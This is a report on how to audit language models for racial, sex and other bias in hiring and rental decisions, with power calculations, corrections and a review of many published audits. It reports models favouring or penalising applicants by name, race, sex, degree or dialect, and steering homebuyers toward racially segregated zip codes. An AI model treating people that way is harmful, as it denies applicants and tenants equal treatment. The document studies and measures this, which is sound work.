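An auditor should work out before starting what size of gap the audit could find. By convention, a "reliable" audit finds a true gap 80% of the time, which makes the detection floor 2.8 standard errors. If 5.8% of pairs are discordant, as with GPT-3.5, and all pairs are independent, the floors are:

| Pairs | Standard error (points) | Detection floor (points) |
|---|---|---|
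| 500 | 1.07 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| 24,024 | 0.155 | 0.43 |

With 500 pairs, an auditor would miss a true 2-point gap 54% of the time. Only an estimate above about 2.1 points would be statistically significant, so every audit that detected the gap would also overestimate it. Detecting a 2-point gap reliably takes about 1,130 pairs, and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 4,550.

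The floor also depends on the model. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on the same 24,024 pairs, and the number of discordant pairs ranged from 547 to 3,643, which puts the floor between about 0.27 and 0.70 points. A small pilot gives a rough idea of the rate of discordant pairs to expect.

Many standard sample-size calculators assume separate groups, so using them for paired comparisons is risky. A common shortcut is to multiply the calculator's answer by one minus the correlation within pairs. Kotawala (2026) tested this shortcut in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, using approval rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. With the shortcut, three of the five tools and formulas he checked gave 515 pairs, when the correct number was 1,028.

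### Testing many models at once

If an auditor tests 14 models that have no gap, each at the 0.05 threshold, there is about an even chance that at least one will look biased. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here $0.05/14 = 0.0036$. Two of Gao and colleagues' results on race, for Grok 4.1 Fast ($p = 0.019$) and Gemini 2.5 Flash ($p = 0.041$), are significant at 0.05 but not at the corrected threshold.

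The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged results on average, instead of trying to prevent even one. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

That result and all those before it count as significant. Grok's p-value is ninth of the 14 and falls below its threshold of 0.032, so it passes. Gemini's is tenth and fails because it is above its threshold of 0.036. Benjamini-Hochberg is sensible for deciding which of many products to test further, but an auditor should prefer Bonferroni before publicly accusing one vendor.

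The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the auditor ran, including those left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction across all the comparisons it runs. Correction also raises the smallest gap the audit can detect. With 500 pairs, a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests raises it from 3.0 to 4.0 points.

### "No gap found" and "gap excluded"

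Suppose one audit with 500 pairs finds 15 discordant pairs that favor White names and 13 that favor Black names, and a second audit with 5,000 pairs finds 150 and 130. The gap is 0.4 percentage points in both audits and is not statistically significant in either, but the smaller audit is compatible with a true gap above 2 points and the larger one is not.

An equivalence test formalizes this distinction. Before seeing the results, the auditor chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. A margin of 2 points means accepting up to 200 lost approvals per 10,000 applicants. The test rules out a gap of that size if the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% because the method tests each side separately at 5%. The smaller audit fails because its interval, −1.3 to 2.1 points, extends past 2, while the larger audit passes with an interval of −0.2 to 0.95.

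In their audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews could exclude a one-point difference on the ten-point pain severity scale in every comparison. For decisions about strong opioids, however, their first experiment could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, and they describe the opioid results as "no detected difference, not proof of none". A gap can also be distinguishable from zero and still fall within the margin. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran found a small rating advantage for Black job applicants, but its 90% interval reached only 0.084 points, inside their margin of 0.090.

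### Planted gaps

A bug in the analysis can hide a real gap. If the code mislabels half the names, the two groups will look alike. To check for this, an auditor can add a gap of known size to the data and see whether the analysis detects it at the right size. With the GPT-3.5 data, one could pick 480 approved Black-named applications at random, change their answers to no and rerun the analysis. The gap should rise by 2.0 points.

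Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 to their medical rankings and estimated them as 0.03, 0.08, 0.19 and 0.48. The intervals for the two smallest gaps included zero.

Altering the answers tests only the analysis. To test the prompts and profiles as well, the auditor can change something that ought to matter, such as removing the bookkeeper's accounting certificate. If the selection rate hardly moves, finding no name effect is weak evidence that names don't matter. The auditor can also run a null test, which compares groups that should not differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples from the same model. In a name audit, the auditor could repeatedly split the White names at random and compare the two halves. If well over 5% of those comparisons are significant at the 5% level, the standard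 errors are too small.

### Instability

GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 5.8% of the pairs. This flip rate doesn't measure discrimination alone, because a model can change its answer even when the request stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran identical medical cases through AI agents. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between identical runs, and the rates for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to 0 removed the differences in three of four models run on the researchers' own computer, but a model on a hosted service still gave different decisions 2.3% of the time. Gao and colleagues treated their temperature-0 answers as deterministic, so some of their discordant pairs may be noise. However, random noise would change answers about equally in both directions, so it can't explain a split of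 953 to 443.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that the model approves an application under each of two names. Two identical runs under name $j$ disagree with probability $f_j = 2p_j(1-p_j)$, and the expected flip rate between the names is

$$\frac{f_1+f_2}{2} + (p_1-p_2)^2$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of accepting an application under one name and a 60% chance under another. The gap is 10 points, but changing the name flips the decision 50% of the time, compared with an average of 49% when the application is rerun with the same name. A flip rate close to this baseline is therefore not evidence of fairness. McNemar's test is better at finding a gap between groups because it compares the number of flips in each direction.

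But a small group gap can also result from large effects that cancel out. Suppose GPT-3.5 had given different decisions 3% of the time when an identical request was repeated. The remaining 2.8 percentage points of the flip rate would be the average squared effect of the names on the chance of approval. The names could have shifted each application's chance by about 17 points, up for some and down for others, or completely reversed the decision for 2.8% of applications. Either is compatible with an average gap of 2.1 points. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) found group gaps of at most half a percentage point in decisions on consumer complaints, while 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs of rewordings got different decisions.

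To measure instability, the auditor can repeat identical requests and make irrelevant changes, such as reordering the bookkeeper's skills, while keeping the name the same. If the model's decisions change, the employer has a problem even if the callback gap is zero, because some applicants are losing interviews for no reason.

### The numbers to report

An audit report should give at least the following figures for each response format:

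| Figure | GPT-3.5 race test |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date and temperature | GPT-3.5-turbo, released May 2023; test date not reported; temperature 0 |
| Matched pairs, and discordant pairs in each direction | 24,024; 953 and 443 |
| Selection rates, which are also needed for impact ratios | 91% overall |
| Callback gap and 95% interval | 2.12 points (1.82 to 2.43) |
| Number of independent clusters | 6,006 postings |
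| Detection floor | 0.43 points |
| Comparisons run, and the correction used | 14 for race and 13 for sex; Bonferroni |
| Equivalence margin and 90% interval | No margin set; 1.87 to 2.38 points |
| Planted gap and the amount recovered | Not reported |
| Disagreement between identical runs | Not reported |

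## What audits of résumé screening have found

Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names in GPT-3.5, but other audits of GPT-3.5 found that it favored women or non-White applicants. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested also lean that way. Newer models have replaced nearly all of those audited before 2026, so the sizes of the gaps in the older models are mostly of historical interest. The older audits still show how much the result depends on what the auditor asks.

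### Audits of models from 2023 and 2024

Some of the earliest evidence of a preference for women and non-White people came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write 70 questions about decisions such as job offers, mortgages, visas and parole. Each question described a person in a paragraph, and "yes" was always the better answer for that person. The researchers filled in ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 versions, and recorded the probability that Claude 2 assigned to "yes". They compared each group with 60-year-old White men in log odds:

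$$\text{score}_g = \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_g$ is the group's probability of a yes and $p_0$ is the probability for White men. If White men got a yes 50% of the time, a group with a score of 1 would get a yes 73% of the time.

Claude 2 favored women, non-binary people and non-White people when the question stated race and gender. When a name was the only clue, the preference was much smaller, and for Black names it was not statistically significant. These results are only loosely related to résumé screening, since two of the 70 questions concerned job offers and none included a résumé. The log-odds score also registers differences that would not change the answer, such as the 0.42 increase when the probability of a "yes" rises from 97% to 98%.

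Gaebler and colleagues found a preference in the same direction using real applications for teaching jobs. They tested eight models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Mistral. Each model summarized the candidate and then gave an overall hiring rating from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than White ones, though the racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues call the preference slight.

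In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers left out the interview transcript, skipped the summary or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. It also persisted when they moved the job from a racially diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia, so the model was not simply matching teachers to students by race.

Salinas and colleagues got the opposite result when they asked GPT-4 for advice. In their hiring task, GPT-4 suggested an initial salary for a named security guard, software developer or lawyer. Other tasks included buying a car from someone and predicting an election. They asked 42 questions about 40 names 100 times each, for 168,000 answers. Across most tasks, names associated with Black people and women led to worse outcomes, and names associated with Black women led to the worst. Adding a relevant number, such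 as the applicant's previous salary, removed the differences in most tasks. Without that number, the prompts gave the model little information about a person besides a name. A full résumé supplies much more, so I would apply this result to salary advice and not to screening.

*The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 slightly favored White names when asked for a general rating of a résumé. The researchers put 32 names on ten résumés, each for a different occupation, and asked for scores from 1 to 100 using three prompts, repeating each request 50 times. In the general ratings, Hispanic names scored 0.75 points lower than White names, Black names 0.91 lower and Asian names 1.14 lower. The researchers found no significant racial difference when they asked how likely the model would be to interview or hire the person. Despite the repetitions, these results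 rest on only ten résumés and four names for each combination of race and sex.

Armstrong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write résumés for the same names. It gave women about 16 months less experience than men. It included work or education abroad in 15 of the 80 résumés with Asian names, but in none of those with White or Black names. These stereotypes are more striking than the one-point differences in scores, but they matter for screening only if the model fills in details about applicants or if the same associations affect its scores.

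The largest of the older audits shows why race and sex need to be analyzed together. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random, so the groups were equal on average instead of in matched pairs. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If the groups are the same size, the average difference between Black and White applicants is

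$$\frac{0.379 - 0.303}{2} - \frac{0.223 + 0}{2} \approx -0.07$$

An auditor who looked only at race would have found almost no difference, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men. An and colleagues also calculated how the chance of being hired would differ if an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

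VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes the published version of this study, which added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men below White men. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, also found a preference for women. Seven of the ten models they tested were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. This is a fairly low bar for finding bias, since each additional industry tested is another chance to find it.

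### What the "85%" means

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that résumés with White-associated names did significantly better in 85% of its statistical tests. HR Dive reported this much-quoted figure as the AI tools favoring White-associated names 85% of the time, which could be misread as a share of applicants or a gap in selection rates.

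Wilson and Caliskan tested the retrieval step of screening with three embedding models. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put 80 names on the résumés. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity to it. They then ran 27 chi-square tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, to check whether the selected résumés were evenly divided between Black and White names.

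White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. In the tests of sex, men's names did better in 14 of 27 and women's in 3. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 tests comparing them. The race percentages may pool results from several cut-offs, because 8.6% matches 7 out of 81 but no whole number out of 27.

None of this shows how large the differences were. For accounting jobs, for example, there were 133 résumés and 99 job descriptions. Putting each of 80 names on every résumé gives 10,640 versions, of which the system selects 10%, or 1,064, for each job description. That makes 105,336 selections in total. If 50.5% of those had White names, the selection rates would be 10.1% for White names and 9.9% for Black names, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. If the test pools all the job descriptions, the chi-square statistic would be about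 10.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance, so the occupation would count toward the 85%. The true gaps may well have been larger. Wilson and Caliskan plotted the differences in selection rates, and those are the figures to compare with other audits.

Even the direction of the racial gap depended on the choice of names. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names about as common as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The main test is closer to what real applicants would experience, because White applicants tend to have more common names. Using equally common names isolates race better, but it brings in names such as Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest an older person. The Black men's names in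 both comparisons included Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, so religion may account for part of the penalty.

All three models are also derived from Mistral-7B, and one was built by further training another, so they are not independent examples. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) later wrote in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that Black men's names were "selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's. They mean that Black men's names came out ahead in none of the 27 tests, but the system could still have selected thousands of résumés with those names. The study is good evidence that embeddings respond to names, but we can't infer much from it about how many interviews anyone would lose.

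### Fourteen models on the same pairs

Gao and colleagues provide the best comparison of older and newer models because they gave them all the same test. In the prompt, they told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. They included the employer, job title, location and date from a real entry-level posting, but not the job duties, and then an invented candidate's profile. To compare men and women, they used 48,048 matched pairs per model, twice as many as for race. They did not report a sex result for Grok.

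In this table, positive gaps favor White or male names. An asterisk marks gaps that remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

| Model | Release date given | Approved in race test | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
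| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
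| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favored White names and the only one that significantly favored men. After the correction, seven of the 13 later models favored Black names and the other six showed no clear racial gap. Nine of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favored women.

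The date listed for Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably a year too early. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the sex test, and Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Something in the setup may have changed between the two runs, so I would not rely much on that model's results.

### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in post-training, when developers teach a model that already predicts text how to answer people. In their account, GPT-3.5 still reproduced racial patterns in its training text, developers then overcorrected, and the newest methods have moved models toward neutrality. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training. Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the reversal in Claude. The model may have generalized too far from training examples meant to counter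 racism and sexism, or the people who rated its answers may have had different preferences from the average American voter.

This is plausible, because Hofmann and colleagues' earlier comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggests that training on human feedback can make a model's explicit associations with Black people much more favorable. But all 14 models in the hiring audit, including GPT-3.5, had been through post-training. Gao and colleagues did not run the same pairs through one model before and after post-training, which would be necessary to isolate its effect.

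The audit also includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, so a feature of that model could be mistaken for a feature of its whole generation. Claude 2, from the same year, favored non-White people in Tamkin and colleagues' test and was one of the eight models in Gaebler and colleagues' audit.

GPT-3.5 doesn't consistently fit that account either. Gaebler and colleagues found that its January 2024 version favored women and non-White candidates. Gao and colleagues give only the model's original 2023 release date, but a request in 2026 for GPT-3.5 that named no version probably went to the January 2024 version. If so, the two audits found opposite gaps in the same model, and Gao and colleagues' result didn't come from a 2023 version.

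Gao and colleagues also argue that a common mechanism shifted the race and sex gaps together, because the two gaps are correlated across models. The correlation in their table is about 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5, so among the later models, how strongly a model favors Black names barely predicts how strongly it favors women.

The return to neutrality appears mainly in OpenAI's models, whose race gap goes from 2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14 points. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, favors Black names by 1.60 points. Size or other details of training may matter as much as age. Meta's two Llama models came out four months apart, but the smaller has a gap of −3.01 points and the larger −0.16.

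Gao and colleagues turned off reasoning for GPT-5.4-mini and required one-word answers from every model. Vohra and Ravikiran found smaller gaps in some tests when models reasoned first, as did Karvonen and Marks, so the results from Gao and colleagues may not carry over to a product that uses reasoning. I think the change in direction between GPT-3.5 and the later models is real for this test. Post-training is the most likely cause, but the audit doesn't show that, and it doesn't show that 2023 models in general favored White applicants.

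### Résumé summaries and ranking software

A recruiter who reads a model's summary instead of its score may still get a different impression of the applicant depending on the name. Nghiem and colleagues had four models write 982,656 four-sentence summaries of synthetic résumés. The first three sentences had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how well the applicant fit the job. Changing the name had little effect on the facts or on how positive the summary sounded, but in a minority of cases it noticeably changed the fourth sentence. For example, Llama credited the same applicant for a chief executive job with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name.

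The researchers then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, judge each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. A judge saw either the original résumé, only the fourth sentence or the whole summary. Each applicant appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. If $k$ of the eight versions reached a cut-off of 6, the share of name pairs with different decisions was

$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

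So if two of the eight versions passed, 43% of the pairs disagreed. The averages for the summaries written by Gemma were:

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges scored the original résumés, average scores differed by race. These differences nearly disappeared when the judges saw only the fourth sentence of the summary, but more individual decisions depended on the name. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed that increase. However, less stable decisions would be expected from a judge with only one sentence to go on. With the whole summary, one judge's decisions were slightly more stable than with the résumé, and the other's were slightly less stable.

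Much of the instability has little to do with names. Of the cases in which a new name strongly changed the tone of a summary's fourth sentence, 72% to 88% also changed strongly when the researchers reran the model with the same name. An employer could find most of the unstable cases by generating each summary twice. Both judges were models, so it's still unclear how human recruiters would respond.

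Staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup have tested ranking software for biases beyond race and sex. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had language models write 100 base résumés for five jobs. They added signals of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence and ranked the results with an embedding model. They included unqualified candidates so that the audit could also catch signals that wrongly raised a candidate's rank.

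The changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' tolerances for every signal. Measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and of ranking quality gave borderline results. One of those results was for the neutral résumés, which carried no added signal, and this suggests the thresholds sometimes flag ordinary variation. Because the test covered five jobs, it demonstrates the method more than it evaluates ranking software.

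### Age, disability and applicants outside the United States

Most of these audits tested only race and sex in an American setting. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2 gave less favorable answers about people over 60 than about younger people. Their questions stated the person's age as a number, which résumés rarely do, and some concerned decisions such as organ transplants, where age may be medically relevant. The result is a good reason to test screening models for age bias, but it doesn't measure how large that bias is in résumé screening.

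Wilson and Caliskan cite an experiment by Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT ranked résumés. It ranked résumés that mentioned a disability-related award first in only 25% of cases. These résumés could even rank below those without the award. An extra award should normally help, so this result is hard to explain except by the mention of disability.

Armstrong and colleagues recount a study by Lippens in the Netherlands, which found that GPT was less likely to recommend interviewing people with non-Dutch names, including Arab and Asian names. The study found no overall preference between men and women, but the effect of sex varied with ethnicity. Armstrong and colleagues got different results with English prompts for American jobs, so an audit that finds no bias in one country is weak evidence that a model is unbiased in another.

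### Why the audits disagree

The table uses each study's own measure, so the sizes are not directly comparable from row to row.

| Audit | Models and format | By race | By sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2; probability of yes | Favored non-White people; much weaker with names, and unclear for Black names | Favored women |
| Salinas and colleagues | GPT-4 and others; salaries and other advice | Mostly favored White names | Mostly favored men |
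| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5; scores from 1 to 100 | Favored White names by 0.75 to 1.14 points with one of three prompts | No clear difference |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight models; ratings from 1 to 5 | Slightly favored non-White candidates | Slightly favored women |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5; scores from 0 to 100 | Black men 0.30 below White men; Black women 0.16 above White women | Favored women by 0.45 points |
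| Wang and Wu | Ten models; hiring benchmark | Not tested | Seven models biased against men in at least one industry |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models; similarity | White names better in 85.1% of tests, but in 22.2% with equally common names | Men's names better in 51.9% of tests |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5; yes or no | Favored White names by 2.12 percentage points | Favored men by 1.92 percentage points |
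| Gao and colleagues | Later models; yes or no | No clear gap, or favored Black names by up to 3.01 percentage points | No clear gap, or favored women by up to 5.80 percentage points |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Four models; résumé summaries | Little difference in facts or tone on average | Little difference in facts or tone on average |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Embedding model; ranking | Not tested | Scores and shortlists within tolerance |

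Part of the disagreement comes from how gaps are measured. In percentage points, GPT-3.5's race gap of 2.12 looks similar to the 3.20 that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers in 2004. The impact ratios, which divide the lower group's rate by the higher group's, differ much more. GPT-3.5 approved about 92.1% of White-named candidates and 89.9% of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.98, while the ratio in the 2004 experiment, where callbacks were rare, was 0.67. GPT-3.5's gap looks larger when measured by rejections, because it rejected Black-named candidates about 27% more often. Claude 3 Haiku approved roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79. That is the only result in Gao and colleagues' audit that falls below the four-fifths threshold, and it disadvantages men.

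Standardized differences can make a small gap in scores look large. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 audit of résumé screeners, reports values of Cohen's $d$ above 2, which researchers would normally call enormous. The paper explains that $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and that some models give nearly the same score every time. If the standard deviation is only half a point, a one-point difference on a 100-point scale gives a $d$ of 2.

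Differences in task and response format explain other conflicts. Salinas and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues found preferences in opposite directions, even though they used versions of GPT-4 released only a few months apart. Salinas and colleagues gave the model little information about a person and asked for advice, while Gaebler and colleagues asked it to rate a detailed application. Changing the prompt alone can also have a large effect. When Karvonen and Marks added workplace details to the prompt, models that had shown little bias without them produced gaps of up to 12 points.

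The choice of cut-off can also change which group appears to be favored. In Gaebler and colleagues' analysis of the original applications, GPT-3.5 gave the top rating more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White applicants, but it gave White applicants a rating of 4 or higher more often. These estimates were imprecise, and the real applicants also differed in their qualifications.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found none, a disagreement that the model's age can't explain. Salinas and colleagues suspect that the second audit's yes-or-no answers were too coarse to show a difference. But Gao and colleagues detected small gaps with yes-or-no answers, using tens of thousands of pairs. They attribute the second audit's result to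 its résumés, which differed between candidates in education and experience as well as in names.

A change between model generations is clear only when one auditor gives old and new models the same test, as Gao and colleagues did. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) also found less bias by race and sex in recent models, though bias by educational background remained. But most of the 2024 models in An and colleagues' published study still scored Black men below White men, so the reversal doesn't hold for every test or every combination of race and sex.

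One disagreement remains after conversion to the same units. With An and colleagues' cut-off of 80, GPT-3.5 favored women by about 2.3 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues found that it favored men by 1.9 points. The two teams used different profiles and prompts, possibly different versions of the model, and approval rates of about 35% and 91%. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, but the measure and the model generation can't. Running one dated version of GPT-3.5 on both sets of profiles, at both approval rates, would be an easy way to find out which difference matters.

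## What audits of rental decisions have found

Few researchers have given a language model a full rental application and asked it whether to accept the tenant. Most housing audits test the advice models give to people looking for a home. Rozado's experiment on choosing between a man and a woman included tenancies and evictions, but he combined them with other kinds of decisions. The main court case discussed below is about a proprietary tenant score, not a language model.

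### Ratings of one rental file

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, October 2026) came closest to testing a rental decision. In the study, 18 models from 12 developers rated an application for a one-bedroom apartment costing $1,500 a month, from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). The applicant always had an income of $60,000 a year, a credit score of 680, good references from two landlords, and no missed rent or evictions in the past five years.

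The prompts differed only in how they described the applicant: young or old, White or Black, a man or a woman, a citizen of a Western or non-Western country, and with or without an undergraduate degree. Each model rated each of the $2^5 = 32$ versions ten times. Chupilkin ran the same test for a $10,000 loan and for a final interview for an operations manager. An asterisk marks differences whose 95% interval excludes zero.

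| | Rental | Loan | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 88.51 | 77.29 | 94.68 |
| Black minus White | +1.62* | +0.94* | +1.14* |
| Woman minus man | +0.72* | +0.53* | +0.37* |
| Degree minus no degree | +1.22* | +1.54* | +2.13* |
| Old minus young | −0.09 | −0.41* | −0.38* |
| Non-Western minus Western | −0.03 | −0.61 | +0.20* |
| Black women with degrees minus White men without | +3.56* | +2.94* | +3.66* |

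In the rental test, all 18 models rated Black applicants higher than White ones, and 17 rated women higher than men. Having a degree raised the rating in only 12 models. The loan test had more exceptions to the racial pattern. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rated Black borrowers lower than White ones.

White men without degrees had the lowest average of the eight groups in all three tests, as the title says. But the three separate effects predict this almost exactly. Since each trait was equally common, White men without degrees should fall below the overall average by half the sum of the effects:

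$$88.51 - \frac{1.62 + 0.72 + 1.22}{2} = 86.73$$

Their actual average in the rental test was 86.62, and the same calculation is about as accurate for loans and jobs. The models therefore gave almost no extra penalty for the combination.

These differences would change many decisions only if the landlord's cut-off were close to the average rating. Chupilkin used a single, fairly strong file per setting, so the results may not hold for tenants with weaker records. His intervals describe how much the effects vary between models, not between applications. He also stated race outright, and Tamkin and colleagues found a much weaker preference when a name was the only clue.

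A landlord who already has an applicant's income and payment history learns little from a degree, which makes the models' preference for degrees harder to justify. Because a smaller share of Black than White Americans have degrees, this preference could also offset a small part of the models' direct preference for Black applicants.

### Steering people to different neighborhoods

Steering means directing people to different neighborhoods because of race or another protected trait. The Fair Housing Act prohibits it, but it happens before anyone applies, so rejection rates don't reveal it. Suppose a model sends one bookkeeper to Chicago's North Side and another, with the same budget, to the South Side, and each gets the first apartment she applies for. The landlords' selection rates are equal, but the model may have helped keep the city segregated. To detect steering, an auditor has to compare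 the places the model recommends.

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) reports that in 2024 Liu and colleagues sent 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in ten large US cities to GPT-4. The model tended to direct Black and White people to neighborhoods where their own race was the majority, especially in more segregated cities. It often directed people with housing vouchers, which are public subsidies that pay part of a tenant's rent, to areas with fewer opportunities.

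Samad and colleagues extended the test to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The models recommended five zip codes to a home buyer described as Black, Hispanic or White, or with no race given. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the share of a zip code's residents who were of a given race and how often the model recommended that zip code. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the zip codes by either measure gave the same order.

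In all four cities, some models steered Black and White buyers toward zip codes with more residents of their own race when the prompt gave only the buyer's race. The same happened to Hispanic buyers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. More models usually did this when the prompt also included the buyer's preferences. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black buyers looking for a family home to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They sent the other buyers, who had the same preferences, mainly to the North Side.

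In Houston, unlike the other cities, models steered Hispanic buyers away from zip codes with more Hispanic residents, and adding preferences reversed the pattern for Black buyers. Prompts about budget and commuting distance produced little steering outside Houston. An audit that covers only one city or one kind of request could therefore miss steering.

The correlations for White buyers are weaker evidence of steering than those for Black buyers, because a model that sends everyone to mostly White areas will show a positive correlation for White buyers even if it ignores race. Liu and colleagues had found that GPT-4's recommendations to people who gave no race were most like those it gave White people. Samad and colleagues also tested older models without internet access and stated the buyer's race explicitly.

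Lo found almost no difference by renter identity when newer models chose from a fixed set of rental listings. He gave two OpenAI models and Claude Opus 5 the needs of 150 invented New York renters, with 120 real listings for each, and varied the renters' names and whether they disclosed a housing voucher. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of 48 differences was significant. It favored voucher holders, for whom Claude's recommendations were $27.60 a month closer to the cheapest suitable listings. None of another 105 comparisons of the neighborhoods around the recommended listings showed a significant difference.

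The fixed list is one likely reason for the different result. A model given rents and commuting times can rely less on assumptions about where a person would fit in, and the most concrete requests in Samad and colleagues' study also produced the least steering. Lo's models were also newer, which could also explain the difference. Running them on the open-ended zip code prompts would help separate the two explanations.

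Lo did find a problem that affected renters of every group. For 39% of the recommended listings, the model's input included another that was cheaper and closer to work, with at least as many bedrooms. The better listing was typically $900 a month cheaper. A renter who sees only five addresses has no way to know that a better listing was available.

### Dialect in messages to landlords

Landlords also read emails and chat messages, in which dialect may suggest an applicant's race. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) adapted Hofmann and colleagues' method to housing. They put 260 sentences into prompts about screening tenants, accepting neighbors and choosing roommates. Each sentence appeared in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, the variety that Nigerian schools and institutions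 use. They measured the probability that ten open models assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady".

The table gives the average change in log probability from standard American English in the tenant-screening prompts. An increase of 0.181 means a word is about 20% more probable.

| Dialect | Negative words | Positive words |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | +0.032 | −0.219 |
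| Nigerian Pidgin | +0.181 | +0.098 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.071 | +0.159 |

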